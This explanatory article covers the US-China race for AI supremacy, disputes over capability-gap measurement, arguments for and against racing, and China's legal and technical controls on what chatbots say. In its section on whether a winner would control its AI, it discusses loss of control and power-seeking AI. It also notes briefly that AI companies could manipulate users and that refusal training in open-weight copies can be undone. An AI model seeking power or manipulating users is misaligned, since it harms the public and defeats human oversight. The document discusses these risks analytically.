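# The race for AI supremacy and the use of AI for propaganda and information control

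## What do people mean by a race for AI supremacy, and where does propaganda come in?

The race for AI supremacy is the competition among states and companies, chiefly American and Chinese ones, to build and use artificial intelligence ahead of everyone else. In a race, each side speeds up because it fears that another will get there first. AI supremacy means a lead large enough to give its holder a lasting military, economic or political advantage over rivals. Politicians often call this race an arms race. Hatz found in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) that scholars of AI governance mostly do not, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.

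Propaganda comes into the race because its most prominent products are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people ask about wars, elections and governments. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Whoever can influence a chatbot's answers can use it for information control, the deliberate shaping of what people can find out. Information control works through censorship, which removes content, or through propaganda, which promotes content that a state or other power makes or spreads to move opinion in its favour.

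### Three kinds of lead

People who say a country is winning the AI race may mean that it has the best model, that its models have the most users, or that it has turned AI into military and economic strength. A country can have one of these without the others.

Who has the best model is the easiest part of the race to measure, and most headlines are about it. Researchers give the same tests to many models and call the most capable ones at a given time frontier models. How widely models are used is a separate matter. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a 2025 report from the US standards institute, found that the Chinese company DeepSeek was behind American rivals in both performance and adoption, but also that its products were helping to drive a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any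 single lab*, Gul (2026) gives the example of Xiaomi, which makes over a hundred products. Within a year of releasing its first models, it had nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

The military and economic lead is the broadest of the three and the hardest to measure. The Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an essay from before ChatGPT, compared the two countries on consumer products, financial markets, research, competitions, talent and national conditions. Much of its case for China rested on technology in daily use, such as payment apps, cameras and drones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also treats applications as a separate contest, and the one China is most likely to win, given its strength in manufacturing.

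### From AlphaGo to DeepSeek

Histories of the race usually start with the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 a stronger version won all three games against China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Two months later China's government published a national plan to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Belfer Center essay calls AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that prompted a national effort in science in the United States.

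In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He also said that he would not want anyone to hold a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led, but people who quote him tend to leave this out.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the race centred on language models. The next shock hit the United States. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund, released R1, a model that cost less than similar American ones. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, according to Gul, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

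R1, the model the markets were reacting to, was close to the frontier but about four months behind it. It scored about 139 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many tests. That put it between two OpenAI models, o1-mini of September 2024 (137) and o1 of December 2024 (143).

### The contestants

Gul describes the frontier of American AI as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of model makers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (maker of GLM) and MiniMax compete with large companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The leading American companies mostly keep their models closed, so users can reach them only through the company's own service or its partners. Chinese companies more often release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters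 so anyone can run or alter them.

The Chinese and U.S. governments are also competing. China sets targets and presses for technological self-reliance. The United States uses export controls, which are limits on selling goods or technology abroad, to keep the most advanced chips out of China. Other countries want their own models, partly to avoid depending on either power. France has Mistral, the United Arab Emirates has its Falcon models, and Russia has systems from Sber and Yandex.

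### How far apart the leaders are

The United States leads in AI capability. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 (CAISI, 2026).

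The method comes from school examinations. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each test task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which works out at about 14 times the odds. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 times in 100. To get from points to months, analysts plot scores against release dates and ask when the American frontier passed the Chinese model's level.

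Estimates of the gap differ partly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched American models only two months older. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, found near-ties in competition mathematics, but on an unpublished software test V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and questions from those tests can leak into its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

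How the gap is defined matters as much. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level). For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, the backward-looking gap was about a month and a half on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and about five months on a preliminary Epoch score. The forward-looking gap was forecast at 11 months, measured against Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April. That forecast relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

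Judgments about who leads in AI can go out of date quickly, as happened with Kimi K3. When the model was released, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes tested only hacking skills and did not estimate how many months apart the models were overall. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

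Estimates of the gap vary with the skill and model tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as an American model six months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

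Some outlets give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage instead of in months. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from June 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put the figure at around 3% in October. Neither figure can be converted into months. Models' scores bunch together as they near the maximum on a test, so a small percentage gap can still mean a long lag.

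The newest ranking, by contrast, suggests that the American lead has grown. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten on 8 December 2026. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of four points in January. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis had since given more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. But new releases also affected the scores, with the best American score rising by seven points in little more than a month and the best Chinese score by one.

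In the 2026 measurements, Chinese models are about half a year behind American ones. The lag is longer on private tests and has probably grown since the autumn. China might not catch up even if American companies paused for six months. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, point out that some Chinese capability derives from American work, for example through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is uncertain how much does, but Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

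### Where someone can shape an answer

A chatbot is a language model with other software around it, and there are five places where someone can change what it tells people.

The earliest stage is pre-training. The model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to get better at predicting what comes next. Developers choose which text to include, but governments can influence what is available by deleting web pages or by filling many outlets with state-coordinated media, which is news text they have scripted or selected. Publishing text on the web to influence models is called data seeding, or "LLM grooming".

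Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. People or other models write sample answers and grade the model's attempts, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn high grades. This process teaches the model what to refuse and what tone to take, and it can also teach a political line. Researchers look for the effects mainly by measuring the refusal rate, which is the share of questions a model declines to answer, and slant, which is the tendency of its answers to favour one government, party or position.

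The other three places lie outside the model's parameters. Companies place hidden instructions (a "system prompt") ahead of the user's question, and can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model. Many chatbots also search the web and write their answers from the pages they find, so anyone who controls the search results, or gets pages to rank high in them, can affect the answers. Finally, filters check questions and answers and can block or replace them. Users often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

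This division matters for open-weight models because a downloaded copy keeps the effects of training but does not include the company's instructions, search and filters. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by running downloaded copies on its own servers, and warned that the developer's online service might give different results. Two researchers can therefore report different answers from the same chatbot, and both be correct, if one uses the company's website and the other runs a copy on their own machine. Owners of a copy can also change it, and AISI notes that they can often undo refusal training easily.

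### Three propaganda risks

A state may control the chatbots its own people use. It can act at all five places because the developers are subject to its laws, as China's content rules illustrate. It needs authority over the services available at home, but not the world's best model. The Belfer Center essay argues that AI is "mission critical" for the Chinese Communist Party because it could help the Party govern 1.4 billion people.

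A state may also influence chatbots that other people use. Even without a lead in AI, it can publish text online for foreign models to train on or search. Its companies can also export models whose training has given them a slant. This second method depends on the race, though more on winning users than on getting the top test scores. NIST listed censorship in DeepSeek's models among possible risks to American national security.

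The remaining risk is that propagandists can use AI to produce their material. A model can write articles, invent people or run fake accounts, often as part of a covert influence operation, a campaign to move opinion that hides who is behind it. The chatbots the public uses may be unaffected. Propagandists do not need a frontier model if a cheaper one writes well enough, and they can run an open-weight model on a private computer, where its developer cannot see the use. The Chinese government also worries about this. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that people could use AI-generated audio and video to spread "political rumors" on a massive scale, ABC News reported.

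## Why is losing the race said to be so dangerous, and does the argument hold?

A government doesn't need to lead in AI to control the chatbots its own people use or to publish text for foreign models to learn from. The case for winning the race therefore depends on the larger fear that the leader could dominate other countries permanently, using propaganda as one way to keep power.

People who make this case rarely set it out step by step. In outline, it has three premises and a conclusion:

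1. A large enough lead in AI can become lasting dominance.
2. The winner's political values travel with its AI systems.
3. An authoritarian winner would use those systems for propaganda and repression.
4. So democracies must win, even at some risk.

The conclusion also depends on two often unstated assumptions: that a democratic winner would be much less dangerous than an authoritarian one, and that the winner could control its own AI.

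### Who makes the argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made this argument in a series of essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI first and keep advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists four ways AI could help a government seize or hold power: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. As evidence on propaganda, he notes that some people already form romantic attachments to chatbots or develop delusions while talking to them. He believes far more capable systems that knew people for years could persuade many or even most of them to adopt any ideology. He thinks this influence would be much more powerful than anything people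 now fear from TikTok.

He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democratic governments come second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies such as his own fourth.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei illustrates the value of a lead by imagining a data centre running the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

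Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented a starker choice in a Washington Post article in July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would shape AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to cement their power, and that there was no third option.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which was mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarises and criticises his position. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and he wanted the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. He thought that with a healthy lead, it could spend some of its time on safety and then negotiate an international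 safety regime from a position of strength.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more concerned with who sets the rules. Its *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) covers warfare, state power, genetic engineering and catastrophic risks. It argues that even a near-tie with China would be hazardous, because the two countries would probably not agree on limits, and standards would fall on both sides. It rates the chance of cooperation on state power, including censorship and propaganda, as negligible. It recommends "decisive technical superiority" for the United States and a fund for democratic uses of technology, worth 15% of what China is estimated to spend on buying technology for authoritarian uses.

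### How Chinese officials and state media see it

In Chinese official accounts, it is the United States that wants to dominate. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted from the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, appeared in September, while some American executives were calling for slower AI development and some politicians were rejecting a pause. The experts it quotes said both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. One of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so.

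Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, was more diplomatic. He criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development of AI.

State media articles are good evidence of the message Beijing wants to spread, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders believe. Still, the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's call for a slowdown came with a request for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

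Chinese state media treat those controls as proof of containment. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) quotes an article from Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, that described them as an attempt to strangle the country's industrial development. Some Chinese writers also object to the American model of development. The editors of the journal Beijing Cultural Review, in a commentary translated in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* from the newsletter ChinAI, contrasted the "runaway tech capital" of the United States with a "human-centered" path that they credited to DeepSeek.

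China's government also fears that AI will carry a rival's politics. It treats ideology as a matter of security, as the state security minister's warning about AI-generated "political rumors" showed. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, a Biden-era essay from the American think tank Third Way, says China worries that AI will give a sheltered population information that is too real, while the United States worries that it will give people information that is too fake.

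This fear gives Beijing a reason to restrain its own companies as well as support them. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which policy alternates between control and growth, depending on how strong China's leaders think the country's technology and economy are.

### Does a lead last?

So far, no lead has been long enough to support the argument. Amodei's comparison of Marines and swordsmen assumes a gap of three years, about five times the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured. The United States has had the most advanced AI models since 2023, but this has not given it dominance over China.

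Followers have several ways to catch up. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a US House committee in April, says China is close behind because of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. The nuclear precedent also counts against a lasting lead, since the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. CNAS, though it argues for superiority, acknowledges that America's decisive nuclear advantage was very short-lived.

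Amodei answers that AI may differ from earlier technologies because it can help build its own successors. The leader's AI would then improve faster than anyone else's, and the lead would grow. If AI made progress ten times faster for the leader alone, seven months of work would produce nearly six years of progress at the old pace. But the follower would also use AI to speed up its research, so the lead would widen only if the leader had much better AI researchers or many more chips.

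For this reason, much of the American debate is about chips. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing on behalf of Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Chan agrees that export controls have slowed China in the near term, but thinks they may speed up the development of its chip industry in the longer term.

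Even a country with a lasting lead in AI would still have to turn it into power over other countries. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Rendall and colleagues report a dispute about whether superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find them.

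Amodei is not sure that deterrence would hold. He also suggests that a government might take over another country through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which to threaten a nuclear response. Propaganda matters most to the claim about dominance in this scenario, which requires AI to be far more persuasive than any existing form of propaganda.

The race so far is evidence against lasting dominance, but people still led most AI research during that time. The premise that the winner would stay dominant is a forecast about what will happen when people no longer lead the research.

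### Do the winner's values travel with its systems?

Values could spread through the answers that models give, if training has slanted them, or through rules and standards, which the leading countries are well placed to write. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* relies on the second route, arguing that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

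Neither requires the best model. *China is running multiple AI races*, a March 2026 Brookings commentary by Chan, reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers choose them because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. If AI systems carry political values, China can export its own even while its models remain months behind the best.

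A popular model does not necessarily influence what its users believe, though. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, but most people who want to change a booking do not ask about Chinese politics. The premise matters most where people use a model to learn about the world.

The argument also treats a country's companies and its government as one contestant. Private companies own the frontier models, and their interests often differ from their governments'. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, for example, and Airbnb wants the cheapest model that works. CNAS complains that American technology companies abroad often accommodate authoritarian uses of their technology and sometimes actively support them. An OpenAI victory would therefore spread American democratic values only if OpenAI, its customers and the US government all wanted that. It might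 mainly increase OpenAI's power. Amodei himself warns that AI companies could use their products to manipulate their users on a massive scale.

In China the state has far more power over companies, so a company's success is closer to a success for the government. Even there, the state loses much of that control once a company publishes an open-weight model.

### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

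Amodei's case against China starts with its government's use of AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and its export of surveillance technology to other autocratic governments. He argues that autocrats have until now been limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because people sometimes refuse, and that AI would remove that limit.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay that criticises Amodei's position, points to a gap in this reasoning, since repression at home does not show that a government would try to rule other countries. It notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the Party's use of AI.

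The Party also does not need to win the race to repress its own people. Amodei accepts a version of this point when he describes a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have comparable AI, none can conquer the others, and each can still repress its own population. A democratic lead would help people in China only if democracies used it to weaken or constrain the Chinese government, which is also the use most likely to start a war.

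The comparison also depends on how an American winner would behave. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States. Amodei shares some of this concern. He considers it completely illegitimate for democratic governments to use mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens, and he wants new laws against AI-powered abuses because existing ones may not be enough.

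A Chinese lead would still probably be worse for freedom of information than an American one. American governments face elections, independent courts and a press that can criticise them, and the Chinese government does not. But the difference will stay large only if these protections survive the arrival of powerful AI, and a crash programme that concentrates AI in a few hands would strain them.

### Would the winner control its AI?

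A country gains nothing from winning if it cannot control what it has built. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they cannot tell from this why a model behaves well or whether it will continue to do so in new situations. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the most neglected danger of a race; the more familiar ones are being overtaken and provoking a war. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Racing would leave less time to solve the problem, make governments and companies more secretive, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

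The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

Aschenbrenner answered this objection by saying that the leader could use its head start to slow down and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would choose to slow down, since the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about controlling superintelligence. They say the plan also assumes that China would not attack before the United States had finished.

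A simple inequality shows what the conclusion requires. Racing is worthwhile only if

g × D > r × C

where g is how much racing raises the chance that a democracy leads, D is how much worse an authoritarian victory would be than a democratic one, r is how much racing raises the chance of losing control of AI, and C is the cost of losing control. Suppose that racing raises the chance of a democratic lead by 20 percentage points. Someone who thinks an authoritarian victory would be half as bad as losing control should accept up to ten extra points of risk. Someone who thinks it would be a twentieth as bad should accept only one.

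These numbers are invented, but they show why two people can agree about the dangers of AI and disagree about whether to race. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Exaggerating D therefore does harm, which formal models of races make precise.

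Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of a democratic lead, no longer thinks that the leader should go as fast as it can. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He still worries about AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, and told CBS News that the hardest problem with his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too.

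### Is there a race at all?

Some researchers reject the argument's starting point, that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance and concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Many of those actors have something to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the military, used the threat from China to press for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. The budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won contracts. Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* likewise criticizes companies that use the race to resist regulation. Warnings from those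 who stand to gain can still be correct, but they need independent support.

To see how the story works in practice, Liu and Widder compared what the US government, Chinese state media, and American and Chinese internet users wrote about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1. They used Reddit for the American public and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, for the Chinese public. One comparison concerns DeepSeek's training chips. These were H800s, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under American export controls.

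| | Official view of the chip | Public view of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | A reason to watch Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | A sign that China still depends on Nvidia's software |

The US and Chinese governments both took DeepSeek's R1 as support for what they were already doing. A US House committee asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore, while Xinhuanet wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that export controls could hold back Chinese AI. Reddit users were more interested in Nvidia's loss of nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and engineers on Zhihu celebrated R1 but noted that it still relied on CUDA, the software that runs Nvidia's chips.

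Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race helps to create one. Officials use such talk to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. The study is good evidence that people can use the same event to support opposite stories, but weaker evidence for their further claim that technology enthusiasts in both countries know the race is not simply a fact. Someone who posts about Nvidia's share price may believe in the race, reject it or never have thought about it.

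A different objection is that the two countries are competing for different things. Brookings describes American companies as focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Chinese companies put more effort into making models efficient, getting people to use them, and building AI into cars, phones and robots. Exceptions include the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba, who both talk about AGI. But Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and government, and that AGI is not their goal.

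The two governments also do not always act as if winning mattered most. The United States has loosened its export controls to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China then limited imports of those chips to protect its own chipmakers, even though Chinese AI companies are short of computing power.

### The evidence of real rivalry

The best reply to these objections is that the rivalry is real now, whoever started it. American leaders say openly that they are competing. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* opens with President Trump saying "We are leading China by a lot." Chinese leaders are less direct, but CNAS quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 that AI would help decide whether China could seize the opportunities of a new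 technological and industrial revolution.

Both sides are spending heavily, though far from equally. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

Chips provide the clearest evidence that each side is reacting to the other. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023 because it feared China's progress. According to Chan, those restrictions and earlier ones on the Chinese company Huawei led China to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% of that market before 2023. China's major chipmakers aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within two years,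 and the country's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls.

This fits both the definition of a race and Liu and Widder's account, since a race that began partly as a story can still produce real factories. There is much less evidence of a race to superintelligence, because only the American side is clearly racing toward it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join if Americans keep insisting that it already has.

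### Which premises depend on facts about propaganda

Research on propaganda cannot show whether a lead in AI will last or whether anyone could control superintelligence, but it can test much of the rest of the argument.

If AI systems carry the values of the country that built them, as the argument claims, Chinese models should show a political slant abroad, even in copies that foreigners run on their own computers. Researchers can test this by asking Chinese and American models the same political questions in several languages, and by checking whether any slant remains after users adapt the models. They can also check whether state media influence models made in other countries. If Chinese state media influence American models, an American victory would not keep Chinese propaganda out of them.

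The claim that an authoritarian winner would use AI for propaganda can be partly tested now. China's rules for chatbots, and the answers those chatbots give, show how its government uses the control it already has. Examining American chatbots in the same way would show whether democratic governments and company owners also steer them, and so how different the two kinds of winner might be.

Amodei's prediction that AI could persuade most people of any ideology is the hardest to test, because it concerns years of contact with systems that do not yet exist. Experiments can measure how much a conversation with a current chatbot changes people's opinions, how long the change lasts, and whether more capable models are more persuasive.

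## How does the Chinese state control what chatbots in China say?

China's government makes companies responsible for what their chatbots say. The law sets out what content is forbidden, and companies have to work out how to stop their language models from producing it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes this as an extension of the system China already used for the internet. Under that system, companies remove posts from their own platforms, and the state can fine or close companies that don't comply.

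### The law and the register

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires chatbots to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, violence or obscenity. It also bans "fake and harmful information" but does not define the term.

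Article 17 of the Measures covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to include almost any popular chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The Measures call this "filing", but Pan and Xu describe it as government approval before release.

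After launch, a company that finds illegal content must stop the chatbot from producing it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the model's training data came from. Article 21 takes most of its penalties from existing laws on cybersecurity and data, and lets regulators suspend a service in serious cases.

The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can build and test a model without following them. Regulators can order blocking or other technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. China had already begun to block ChatGPT in February 2023.

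Companies filed 238 services in 2024, by Pan and Xu's count. The Cyberspace Administration of China's November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 by the end of October 2026, including 133 added in September and October. Another 955 apps had registered with the regulator's local offices, a simpler process for apps that use a model already on the register. These apps must display the model's name and number to users.

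### The test a chatbot has to pass

Engineers cannot program a legal ban on "harming the nation's image" directly into a chatbot. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, turns the law into lists and percentages. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight closely follow Article 4, and the others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and unreliable advice in fields such as medicine.

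The standard's appendix on testing calls for companies to keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it every week. They also need at least 2,000 questions that might draw out forbidden content. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of these questions must be free of all 31 risks.

An assessor tests refusals with two further lists, one of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and one of at least 500 that it should answer. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each. With samples of 300, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 questions from the first list (95%) and no more than 15 from the second (5%).

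The second list, of questions a model should answer, prevents a company from passing by refusing everything political. It includes questions about China's system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so the company has to give its chatbot something acceptable to say about them. Under the standard, answers should also fit both common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". These requirements can turn censorship into propaganda, although the standard does not prescribe the answers.

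It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. CSET also reports in *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that China's standards body often waits months to publish the full text of new standards.

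### Campaigns and newer rules

Between formal assessments, the CAC runs campaigns, such as one against the "abuse of AI technology" from April to July 2025. Its report on that campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, shows what it wanted from model makers. Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict rules for collecting web pages. Two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight, improved the software they use to block politically sensitive and pornographic content.

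Another campaign followed in 2026. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts. It also reports that the companies behind four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, had tightened their review of training data and answers. These totals are a poor measure of political censorship because the campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. The 2025 report is better evidence because it mentions political content directly.

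The government has also added rules for particular uses. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry labels. In July 2026, rules took effect for companion chatbots, which simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. These rules mainly address dependency. They require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Article 8 also restricts content, according to Digital Policy Alert's regulation database entry, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services*.

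### What happens to a question

Following the seemingly harmless question "Who is the leader of China?" through a chatbot service shows how the layers of control work and how they can conflict.

The first control is on the data used to train chatbots. Under the standard, companies sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". A source can be a whole website, so if six in every 100 pages on a news site break the rules, the other 94 would be rejected too. Companies then filter what remains. Xi Jinping's name will easily survive this filtering because it appears so often in Chinese news. Information about a protest that the government has suppressed may not, and much of it is already missing from Chinese text after decades of internet censorship. Models made abroad can also learn from text with these gaps and from the state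 media content that fills them.

In post-training, the next stage, the standard makes safety one of the main measures of a good answer, and at least one reviewer must approve each example a company uses to teach the model.

Training alone is not reliable enough for a company that faces penalties. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a 2026 study by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, points out that developers cannot remove every objectionable passage from so much training text, and that a model may answer the same question differently each time. Companies therefore add filters outside the model, much like those they already use for search engines and messaging apps.

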